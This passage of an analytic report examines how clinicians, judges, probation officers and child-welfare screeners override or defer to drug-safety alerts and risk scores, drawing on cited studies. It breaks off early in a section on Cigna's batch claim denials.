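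The two types also need different remedies. About 71% of allergy alerts led to an override that the clinicians considered appropriate, so the allergy rules are the obvious thing to fix. Prescribers should have followed most of the renal alerts, so making those alerts rarer would not help much. The hospital would do better to find out why prescribers dismissed them.

The share of appropriate overrides leaves out the alerts that prescribers accepted, so it is not a catch rate. It does put a lower limit on the share of correct alerts that prescribers overrode. If all 22 accepted renal alerts in every 100 were correct, prescribers overrode 69 of 91 correct alerts, or about three quarters. If some of the accepted alerts were wrong, prescribers overrode a larger share of the correct ones.

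### How clinicians judged the overrides

Most of these judgments came from reading patients' records. According to Poly and colleagues, research groups wrote criteria for each alert type, based on published guidelines and clinical experience, and revised them until they agreed.

Cho and colleagues describe three steps for reviewing overrides of renal alerts. They first looked at six months of kidney measurements to see whether function was steadily reduced. They then searched the record for evidence supporting the prescriber's stated reason, for example that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Finally, they checked whether the prescriber had tried a substitute, monitored the patient's response or revised the treatment. They revised the criteria several times, until agreement exceeded 90% on a trial sample of 50 overrides.

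In the main sample, the reviewers judged 85 of 289 renal overrides (29.4%) appropriate. Their agreement was excellent, with a kappa of 0.93 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1). This shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but it is not evidence that the criteria were right.

The share of overrides judged appropriate can depend heavily on the criteria and the choice of cases. For outpatient renal alerts, Cho and colleagues judged 29.4% of overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the 2014 study, although both studies covered the same three years and found that prescribers overrode 78% of the alerts. The gap is even larger for drug interactions, where Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% of overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in the 2014 study. Slight and colleagues sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override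 rates, so their higher figure isn't explained by choosing prescribers who override less often.

Part of the explanation may be whether a study counts an override as appropriate only if the prescriber follows through. Slight and colleagues first had a physician and a pharmacist screen the drug combinations for known dangers, and 338 of 496 overrides passed. They then checked the records to see whether prescribers had done what their stated reasons implied. Prescribers had promised to monitor the patient in 121 cases, but the necessary test was done in time in only 43. (For digoxin, a heart drug, the limit was two weeks.) Overall, prescribers took the intended action in 214 of the 338 cases. Requiring follow-through lowers the share of overrides judged appropriate from 68% to 43%.

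A reason picked from a menu is weak evidence of judgment. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many of the available reasons were promises to act later, which the doctor had to do as a separate step after dismissing the alert. With some reasons, the doctor deferred to another person, although other users often could not see the reason given. An organisation that asks the people who review its AI to pick a reason for each decision could likewise collect many promises of later action.

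Patient harm is a better test of the criteria. All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that examined harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events. In an intensive-care study from 2016 and 2017, there were 16.5 such events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The people assessing harm did not know how colleagues had rated the overrides. Nearly all the events were possible rather than definite drug injuries, but the sixfold difference suggests that the ratings reflected a real difference in risk.

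### Different wards and different systems

Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern for hospital inpatients in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*. Prescribers overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Across the alert types studied, about 60% of overrides were appropriate. The share was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% for allergy alerts, but only 26.4% for age-related alerts and 2.2% for renal alerts. AHRQ, a US government health-research agency, reports nearly 340,000 overrides in its PSNet summary of the study (2019) and warns that results from one hospital's older, home-built system may not apply to more common systems.

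That warning is justified, judging by the ranges that Poly and colleagues report.

| Alert type | Override rate | Appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Older patients | 2.1% to 87.1% | 14.3% to 57% |
| Renal | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |

The review's range for renal alerts starts at 27%, although its list of studies includes the 12% from 2014. It also gives 46.2% as the lowest override rate of any study and attributes it to the 2017 inpatient paper, but that paper reports 73.3%. The 0% for drug interactions is based on only 15 such overrides assessed in one study, so the true share could have been as high as about 20%.

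Renal alerts had the highest override rate in the intensive-care study, at 97.1%, but 87.5% of the overrides examined were appropriate. After the hospital replaced its home-built software with a commercial system, about half of the renal overrides concerned electrolytes such as potassium. The researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant, and the old system had not given them. Because "renal alert" covered different warnings in the two systems, a hospital cannot assume that a benchmark from another system applies to its own just because the decision type has the same name.

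The same study also shows that the share of appropriate overrides is misleading without the override rate. Only 14.3% of overrides of alerts for older patients were appropriate, by far the lowest share for any alert type. But prescribers overrode just 2.3% of those alerts, so they inappropriately overrode about two in every 100, compared with about 12 in every 100 renal alerts.

Most of these studies were American. In England, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards override 69% of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*).

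### Differences between prescribers

Average override rates can hide differences between prescribers as well as between alerts. In the study by Cho and colleagues, 584 prescribers received 4,120 renal alerts, but 40 of them received almost half. Among those 40, the 25 most frequent overriders dismissed 95.0% of their alerts and the others dismissed 78.9%.

Of the frequent overriders' overrides, 28.4% were appropriate, compared with 31.6% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance in samples of 194 and 95. The frequent overriders still made more inappropriate overrides, about 68 per 100 alerts against 54, because they overrode more often. Cho and colleagues suggest concentrating on the few prescribers and drugs that account for most overrides.

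Physicians' overrides were appropriate more often than nurse practitioners' (32.9% of 173 versus 22.1% of 77). With samples this small, the difference is suggestive at best, and the two groups also prescribed different mixes of drugs. For example, nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic, accounted for 14 of the nurse practitioners' 77 overrides, none of them appropriate, and 12 of the physicians' 173, of which 2 were appropriate.

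The ranking for a single drug could also differ from the overall ranking. For metformin, a diabetes drug, overrides were appropriate in 14 of 26 cases among physicians who overrode less often and in 11 of 53 among frequent overriders. For hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic, frequent overriders had a higher share of appropriate overrides, but the difference was not statistically significant.

About 36% of overrides on renewals were appropriate, compared with about 5% on new prescriptions. This gap was larger than the one between professions or between frequent and less frequent overriders, probably because patients who have taken a drug for years have shown some tolerance of it. Studies of renal alerts should probably separate renewals from new prescriptions before ranking staff.

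### How long prescribers look

McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, proposed measuring the time from when an interruptive alert appears to when it is dismissed. This is a form of review duration. Interruptive alerts have no waiting time before review because they open automatically.

In a study of three years of logs covering 25,965 drug-interaction alerts, the median dwell time was 8 seconds, and the range was 1 to 4,913 seconds (nearly 82 minutes). The longest times presumably include interruptions. Trainee doctors took longer than other prescribers. The ten most frequent alerts had shorter dwell times than alerts that occurred only once.

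A larger study found even shorter times. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, analysed 1,226,644 alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. Doctors and other prescribers closed 67.4% of inpatient alerts in under 3 seconds, and 38.8% of outpatient alerts. The inpatient figures by type were:

| Inpatient alert type | Share of alerts | Median time open |
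|---|---|---|
| Missing workflow data | 49.2% | 2.1 seconds |
| Forgotten action | 33.5% | 2.2 seconds |
| Billing and documentation | 12.9% | 2.6 seconds |
| Patient safety | 4.4% | 5.2 seconds |

The inpatient median of 2.4 seconds therefore mostly reflects prompts such as reminders to enter a patient's weight. Across inpatients and outpatients, patient-safety alerts stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, twice as long as other alerts, but prescribers closed a quarter of the inpatient safety alerts within 2.3 seconds.

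Elias and colleagues excluded drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts because they could not time them accurately, so their 2.4-second median does not show how long doctors at Duke read drug-interaction warnings. McDaniel and colleagues' 8-second median covers only interaction alerts, so the two medians describe different tasks as well as different hospitals.

Safety alerts were more likely to require typing or a change to the order, so their longer times do not necessarily mean that prescribers thought harder about them. Inpatient alerts that needed a typed or menu response stayed open for a median of 7.1 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for those that needed only acceptance. A hospital could raise its average review time by adding a text box, but some of the increase would be time spent typing.

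Doctors also spent less time on an alert as it became familiar. During the study, Duke introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure that asked doctors to give a reason or a planned response. The median time was 10 seconds in the first two months, then fell to 6 seconds in the third and stayed there, possibly because doctors had learned the wording or stopped reading it.

### Whether longer looks lead to better decisions

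In a simulation, more exposure to alerts made people faster but no less accurate. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues asked 127 university students to enter 60 drug orders, of which 10%, 50% or 80% triggered an alert, depending on the group. Everyone then entered another 20 orders with the same ten alerts, half of them relevant.

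Students who had seen few alerts spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each later alert, compared with 10.2 seconds for those who had seen many. The two groups responded correctly to 86.7% and 86.2% of the alerts, respectively. Time spent on an alert was also not associated with correct responses in the whole sample.

The students' odds of responding correctly were 4.5 times as high when an alert was a false alarm they should override as when it flagged a dangerous order they should cancel. Baysari and colleagues suggest that the students learned to override because it let them finish the task and nobody told them when they were wrong. Prescribers rarely get such feedback either. The study found no link between time and accuracy, but this may not hold on a ward, because the students had limited clinical knowledge and no real patients.

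Clinicians can also respond quickly to a useful alert. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, a 2026 quasi-experiment on sinus infections, reports that clinicians acknowledged the alert in a median of 7 seconds, and that optimal antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30% of patients after the alert became visible. Other changes could affect a before-and-after comparison, but supportive care for the same illness, which the alert did not target, barely changed.

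Prescribers who override an alert may still act on the warning later. In a study of drugs prescribed to patients with acute kidney injury, prescribers at first overrode 400 of 487 alerts, or 82%, according to HealthExec's summary of the *JAMIA* paper. Within 24 hours, they had changed or stopped 47% of the drugs concerned. Some may have wanted to examine the patient or wait for a test first, while others may have changed the drug for reasons unrelated to the alert.

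Software can track how clinicians act after an alert by checking whether the alert's cause is still present. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts*, from 2024, applied this method to 11,428 hospital alerts. About 81% of drug-interaction alerts disappeared, compared with 48% of duplicate-prescription alerts and 40% of alerts about unsuitable drugs for older patients. The method takes less work than reading charts, but an alert can also disappear because the treatment has ended.

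### What doctors opened after an alert

System logs can show whether a doctor looked for evidence. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, followed 799 alerts about older patients who had recently left hospital. The alerts went to the inboxes of 75 primary care physicians rather than appearing as pop-ups. The inbox displayed only the message and some links, so a physician who wanted more information had to open part of the patient's record.

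To interpret the logs, the researchers created simulated patients. A physician opened alerts and sections of those patients' records while a data manager identified the log entries each click produced. The researchers could then track what happened in the five minutes after the intended physician opened each of 616 real alerts.

| Alert content | Physician viewed the patient's record at once |
|---|---|
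| Information only | 125 of 445 (28.1%) |
| Recommendation to change a drug | 17 of 31 (54.8%) |
| Recommendation to order a test | 66 of 140 (47.1%) |

The drug-change figure is based on only 31 alerts, with a 95% interval from about 38% to 71%. Still, physicians clearly looked further more often when an alert contained a specific request. No other factor tested, including the number of messages in the inbox, was statistically significantly associated with looking at the record immediately.

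When the logs showed no sign that physicians consulted the patient's record right after an alert, the alert had still stayed on screen for a median of 15 seconds, several times longer than the typical pop-up at Duke.

By the end of the following day, another 330 of the 799 alerts had led physicians to take some action in the patient's record, and 261 had led to none. Opening the record did not guarantee a benefit, since in the original randomised trial the alerts neither increased outpatient visits nor reduced hospital readmissions.

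### When a quick override is reasonable

Doctors often see the same warning many times. A doctor who has already checked a drug combination for a patient may need only a second to recognise the alert when renewing the prescription. Elias and colleagues accept that familiar alerts may take very little time to process, but they suspect that many dismissals in under 2 seconds are due to habit.

Some warnings also have exceptions that doctors know about but the software doesn't account for. In the intensive-care study, many alerts about two blood thinners appeared because the software still treated the first as active when a doctor was switching the patient to the second. Other alerts concerned acetaminophen for patients with a recorded allergy to a combination of acetaminophen and another drug. A prescriber who knew that the other drug had caused the reaction could dismiss the alert almost immediately.

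The strongest defence of overriding alerts is that many are irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a 2022 study, found that 28 of the 382 alerts it examined (7.3%) were clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all of these alerts unread would have been right about 93% of the time, and careful reading would usually have led to the same override. The researchers chose 20 drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the share of relevant alerts across the whole system was probably higher.

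Hospitals may be able to remove non-critical drug-safety alerts without much effect on care. In *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, a 2025 study, 55% of the physicians surveyed admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. Removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what physicians prescribed. This suggests that the removed alerts had little effect on prescribing, so little is lost when physicians leave such alerts unread. But a habit of dismissing alerts unread could do serious harm if it carries over to the few that matter.

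### Measuring alert fatigue

Doctors call that habit alert fatigue. Excessive or irrelevant warnings lead people to pay too little attention to important ones. Elias and colleagues think the interruptions may matter more than the time spent on alerts. Time is probably not the main cause, since the median prescriber at Duke spent only 49 seconds a month on inpatient alerts.

Researchers have usually inferred alert fatigue from overrides and response times, according to *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study. Those measures cannot distinguish a tired doctor from one who has correctly recognised a useless alert. Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026) and found only one with an operational definition of fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a proxy.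 Only three reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue is a more likely explanation when override rates are similar for all alert types, because tired people dismiss everything. If people wrongly override one type in particular, they may misjudge its importance or find it badly designed. Showing that alert less often could then cause dangerous omissions, and stating the risk more clearly might work better.

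The 2014 outpatient results fit neither description neatly. Prescribers were evidently not dismissing every alert, since they overrode only 28.6% of duplicate-drug alerts, but they overrode renal and allergy alerts at nearly equal rates, which looks like indiscriminate dismissal.

Ray and colleagues recommend that future work define alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline. Accepting a correct alert and overriding a wrong one are both appropriate responses, so the measure requires reviewing accepted alerts as well as overridden ones.

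Suppose a hospital reviews 200 alerts in the first month, of which 100 are correct. Prescribers accept 70 of the correct alerts and override 70 of the wrong ones, so 140 responses, or 70%, are appropriate. A year later, they accept 58 of 100 correct alerts and override 58 of 100 wrong ones. The appropriate-response rate has fallen to 58%, although the override rate is 50% in both months. If the lower figure persists, the hospital has a problem that it could not detect from its override log.

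The baseline can be misleading. Staff who are already tired in the first month may show no further decline, and the blood-pressure alert at Duke suggests that behaviour can change within three months. A software change can also lower the rate without any loss of attention. When the intensive-care hospital switched to its commercial system, the number of alerts rose about fivefold and their content changed. After a change like that, the hospital would need a new baseline for each alert type.

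*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, lists proposed treatments for alert fatigue: alerts graded by severity, mandatory reasons for overriding serious ones, and machine learning that suppresses alerts according to each prescriber's past responses. Each has proved feasible in single-site studies. But prescribers overrode both renal and allergy alerts about 78% of the time in 2014, so a system trained only on past responses would have had almost the same grounds for suppressing either. To distinguish them, it would also need the clinicians' judgments of whether overrides were appropriate.

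Those judgments take expert time, and people within a hospital may disagree about whether they are worth it. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, published in October 2026, administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety events. An alert can meet that definition even if doctors dismiss it unread hundreds of times a month. The clinicians who received the alerts wanted them to change treatment and improve patients' outcomes.

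## Risk scores read by judges, prison staff and child-welfare screeners

Overrides of a risk score are harder to judge than overrides of a drug alert, which a clinician can check against the patient's record. A risk score predicts something that has not happened yet, such as a defendant missing a court date, and the decision may stop anyone from finding out whether it would have happened. Even so, courts, prisons and child-welfare agencies have produced some of the best evidence on overrides. Most criminal-justice tools are simple statistical scores rather than modern machine learning, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review *Man and Machine* (2026).

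### How a score becomes a recommendation

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. When judges there decide whether to release a defendant before trial, the law lets them consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

A points system adds up factors such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. It gives one total for the risk of missing court, from 0 to 73, and another for the risk of new crime, from 0 to 30. Software groups each total into a score from 1 to 6 and converts the pair of scores into a recommendation. The recommendation is to detain if the new-crime score is 6, and otherwise to release, with or without regular check-ins. The judge's report also contains information that the points system doesn't use, such as a detailed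 description of the charges. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes.

A recommendation affects judges' decisions separately from the risk score. At the cutoff between scores of 5 and 6, the release rate drops by nearly 14 percentage points. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an article on bail in Kentucky, that the underlying predictions had not changed. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who follows it is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

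Somebody has to choose the cutoff, and moving it would change the override rate even if judges released exactly the same people.

### How a departure is recorded

In the bail study, an override is a mismatch between the software's recommendation and whether the defendant got out of jail. Defendants who don't pay their bail count as detained. If the software recommends release and the judge sets bail that the defendant cannot raise, the case counts as an override, even if the judge expected the defendant to pay. Angelova and colleagues defend this by arguing that judges generally use high bail to detain people.

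Federal probation officers record their overrides. They score each person on 15 items in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), for a total from 0 to 18. The total places the person in one of four risk levels, which guide how closely officers supervise them. An officer who wants a different level needs a supervisor's approval. "Policy" overrides cover people classed as sex offenders, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. All other overrides are "discretionary" and require a written justification.

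The "discretionary" label on overrides was unreliable. In *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016) sorted the written justifications for 3,121 overrides labeled discretionary and found that 45% gave a policy reason. After they corrected the labels, 1,711 discretionary overrides remained.

### Leniency and severity

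Angelova and colleagues' data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 18% of the software's recommendations, but the rate depended heavily on what it recommended.

| Recommendation | Cases per 100 | Override rate | Overrides per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 84 | 12% | 10 |
| Detain | 16 | 54% | 9 |

(The last column adds up to 19 because of rounding.) Judges were far more likely to reject a recommendation to detain than one to release, yet they jailed about as many people against the software's advice as they released against it. As a result, 83% of defendants were released, close to the 84% who would have been if judges had followed every recommendation. A court that monitored only its release rate would barely have noticed the overrides.

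Judges have a reason to prefer severity when the public is watching, because a mistaken override towards leniency can lead to a crime that makes the news, while nobody finds out when a mistaken override towards severity keeps someone in jail who would have caused no trouble. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then soon went back to normal. Overrides towards leniency became rarer during that period, but misconduct rates hardly changed, so there was no sign that decisions had improved.

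When federal probation officers overrode a risk score, they almost always raised the person's risk level. In the 2016 study, they raised it for about 10% of the people who were not already at the highest level and lowered it for 0.2% of those who were not already at the lowest.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A judge who jails more people will usually see less misconduct among those released, but this may reflect strictness rather than skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that judge's results with those of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

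The judge jailed some of that 80%, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. Assuming the extremes gives a range too wide to be useful. If none of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and if all of them would have, no judges did.

A common shortcut is to assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of sentencing in Virginia that did this. The assumption fails if judges jail people for good reasons that the score leaves out, and defenders of overrides believe that judges do.

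Angelova and colleagues instead used the court's rota. The court runs day and night, and within a shift, defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. Judges on the same shift therefore see similar defendants, but they release different shares of them. Suppose that, among defendants below some score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%. Extending the line to a 100% release rate gives an estimated misconduct rate of 16% if the court released everyone below that score. Repeating this at many scores gives an estimate of the misconduct rate the algorithm would have at each judge's release rate.

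On this measure, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. For nearly 70% of judges, overriding the algorithm at random would have led to less misconduct. The results were similar across definitions of misconduct and groups of defendants.

The better judges overrode about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their override rates, even split by direction, would not have identified them. This method can estimate the share of good judges, but its estimate for any one judge is too noisy for a court to use in deciding whom to retrain.

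The 90% figure also depends on the assumptions used. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan (2024), using another dataset and weaker assumptions about what judges want, estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Because 20% is a minimum, it is compatible with the 90% figure, but it is a much weaker claim.

### The randomised trial

Randomly choosing which cases come with a recommendation measures its effect more directly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first field trial to do this with judges, which had a sample of 1,891 and tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on nine factors. Judges followed the PSA's recommendations 70% of the time, an override rate of 30%. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges deciding without it.

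The 70% does not measure the tool's influence, since judges would have made many of the same decisions anyway. The trial found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed an effect as large as the 2.4 points in the mid-Atlantic study. With an even split between the groups and outcome rates near 30%, its margin of error is about four percentage points.

The trial's researchers also compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions judges made without them. The PSA misclassified more people and produced more false positives, which suggests that it recommended cash bail too readily. This is the opposite of the mid-Atlantic result, although the tool and the decision were different. The judges in this trial chose between release on a signature and a small or large cash bail. On this evidence, the judges with the higher override rate had better grounds for overriding.

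### Sex offences in federal supervision

The 2016 PCRA study covers 58,524 people and shows how much an overall rate can conceal.

| Most serious conviction | People | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sex offence | 2,268 | 76.6% |
| Firearms | 8,667 | 12.4% |
| Violence | 2,809 | 10.5% |
| White-collar | 10,963 | 6.1% |
| Drugs | 26,865 | 5.0% |
| Immigration | 2,581 | 3.4% |
| Everyone in the study | 58,524 | 9.4% |

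People convicted of sex offences accounted for 4% of the total but almost a third of the overrides. Without them, the overall override rate would have been 6.7%. Developers of similar tools have suggested that overrides should not exceed 10% of assessments. The federal system met that standard even though its officers overrode three quarters of the ratings for people convicted of sex offences.

Most of those rejections followed a judicial policy that advised officers to place people classed as sex offenders in the highest level while they investigated further. The 76.6% is therefore weak evidence of what officers thought of each rating.

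Rearrests matched the PCRA's original ratings much better than the officers' new ones. Of the 1,272 people whom officers moved from the lowest risk level to the highest, 4.2% were rearrested within a year, compared with 4.0% of those whom officers left at the lowest level and 32.0% of those whom the PCRA itself had rated high.

A possible objection is that closer supervision prevented crimes. People moved from the lowest level to the highest had 3.1 contacts a month with their officers, against 1.1 for those left at the lowest level, and more of them received treatment. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), a later study of 259,571 people, replies that the total rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the old and the new levels. That doesn't answer the objection, because moving the same people between categories cannot change their total. A better reply is that supervision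 would have had to lower arrests to almost exactly the original level's rate in every group, which would be a remarkable coincidence. People moved from low/moderate to high had a rate of 10.8%, against 10.9% for those left at that level, and the rate was 21.0% both for people moved up from moderate and for those left there.

The 2020 study measures predictive accuracy with the AUC, which is the chance that a person who was later rearrested had a higher risk level than one who was not. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For people whose risk levels were overridden, the AUC fell from 0.67 under the original levels to 0.56 under the new ones.

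| Type of override | AUC, original level | AUC, new level |
|---|---|---|
| Sex-offender policy | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The sex-offender policy worsened predictions the most because it put 93% of the people it covered in the same level, which made the level useless for distinguishing between them. Discretionary overrides also worsened predictions, but by less. Over half of the reasons officers gave for them repeated factors already in the score, such as drug problems, so officers were counting these factors twice. Some reasons, such as electronic monitoring, concerned workload and had little to do with risk.

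In the 2020 study, only 54% of the people with a sex-offender override had a sexual offence as their current conviction, so even a breakdown by offence would have missed some of these overrides. Grouping overrides by reason is more useful than grouping them by conviction. The policy has since changed, and officers must now finish a background investigation before assigning a supervision level to people convicted of sex offences.

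In a Canadian study that the 2020 paper reviews, predictions got worse even though 144 of 237 overrides lowered the risk level, so severity is not the whole problem.

### RisCanvi in Catalonia

Prison staff in Catalonia seem to override far less often. They use RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending and of violence in prison, among other things. The usual evidence is a remark by Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice administration, in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Camps said that the algorithm's result matches the one that staff settle on "in 95% of cases, if not more". This implies an override rate of 5% or less, but it is an official's estimate in an interview rather than a published count. (The identical figure for VioGén, the Spanish police tool, is unrelated.)

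Staff interview prisoners at least every six months and enter up to 43 risk factors, from which RisCanvi calculates a low, medium or high rating. About 100 of the 750 daily users are "validators", who decide whether the rating fits the information entered. A judge considering parole typically receives a report that includes RisCanvi's conclusions, according to Euronews (2024).

The 95% figure may understate how often staff depart from the tool. A psychologist who expects a rating to come out too low can score an item more severely, and no override will appear in the records. Cohen and colleagues warned in 2020 that US probation officers might do the same if they lost the power to override. Staff can also accept a rating and then disregard it, since Camps says a low rating does not guarantee release and a high one does not prevent it.

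However, Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, finds it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials. If officials would have chosen harsher ratings on their own, their 95% agreement with the software suggests that they often defer to it. Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias and institutional pressure have made human supervision of RisCanvi and VioGén ineffective. The agreement rate alone is not enough to tell whether that is true.

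It also leaves out prisoners without a current rating. According to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025), 79% of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time.

### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

Researchers usually can't tell which predictions were wrong. If someone given a 10% risk of reoffending does reoffend, the 10% may still have been a good estimate. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers avoid this problem.

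Screeners at the county's hotline decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records, for the risk that a child would later enter care or be the subject of another report. If the score for entering care was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" label, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Screeners could close cases without that label without such approval.

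The fault made some database queries return zeros, so the displayed score was sometimes wrong, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. Two families might both have been shown with a 13 when one should have had an 18. If screeners relied only on the displayed score, they would investigate correctly scored and underscored cases with the same displayed score equally often.

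Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, child-welfare screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. They also investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those given the label by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken labels (the catch rate) and less than 34% of the correct ones (the false override rate), a modest difference. They were worse at catching inflated scores below the highest band, where they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families who really had those scores.

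Screeners who ignored the score would also have investigated more of the underestimated cases, because those families had more worrying records. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore checked whether the tool had changed decisions. After its introduction, screeners investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%. Screeners were evidently using the score without letting a wrong one determine their decision.

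The investigators' findings support the screeners' judgment. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with underestimated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the rest. Some outcomes are again missing, because nobody visited the families whom screeners turned away.

Screeners at the hotline were well placed to catch the tool's errors because they could look up the correct records themselves and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether newer staff would do as well. A diligent screener could also notice the fault, since a parent's history was in the records even when the software had counted it as zero. It would be harder to notice a model giving too much weight to accurate information. Researchers who seed errors deliberately could test both kinds, whereas those studying an accident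 can examine only the errors that occurred.

### Information or inconsistency

Defenders of overrides argue that humans know things the score leaves out, and the hotline is their best example. Critics reply that discretion brings back the inconsistency and bias the scores were meant to reduce. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in Virginia gave Black defendants longer sentences relative to the algorithm's advice. An earlier study by Albright, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, found that Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. At the hotline, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no racial difference in overrides that would have worsened existing disparities.

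Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges add useful information or noise. They trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions using only the facts available to the original tool. A judge who does better than these predictions must be getting something useful from the rest of the case, while one who does worse is adding noise. The 10% of judges who outperformed the original tool also did better than the predictions of their decisions, and the other judges did worse.

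The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

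The form of the recommendations may also matter. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports an online hiring experiment in which people did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they would follow it only when unsure. With its help, they outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm working alone. This approach is untested with judges.

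To settle the dispute in a particular workplace, researchers need to know what happened after each decision, compare people with the algorithm at the same level of strictness, and credibly estimate the outcomes that nobody saw. Bail decisions suit this kind of test unusually well because the law gives judges a single aim. A sentencing judge may also consider punishment and deterrence, and a hotline screener must consider what the caller said and how many investigators are available. Both can be right to depart from a score even when its prediction is accurate, so a test based only on predictions would count some good decisions as mistakes.

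## Insurance claims denied in seconds

It is easier to check whether a medical test was necessary than whether a defendant would have missed a court date, because another doctor can read the patient's records. At the US health insurer Cigna, the dispute is over whether the doctors who signed denials read those records. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described a system that let Cigna's doctors deny claims without opening a patient's file. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published the investigation with The Capitol Forum.

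### How PxDx worked

Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna listed tests and treatments, with the diagnoses it accepted as grounds for each. When a claim came in after treatment, software checked its procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. If the pair was listed, Cigna paid automatically. If not, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

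Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company's doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

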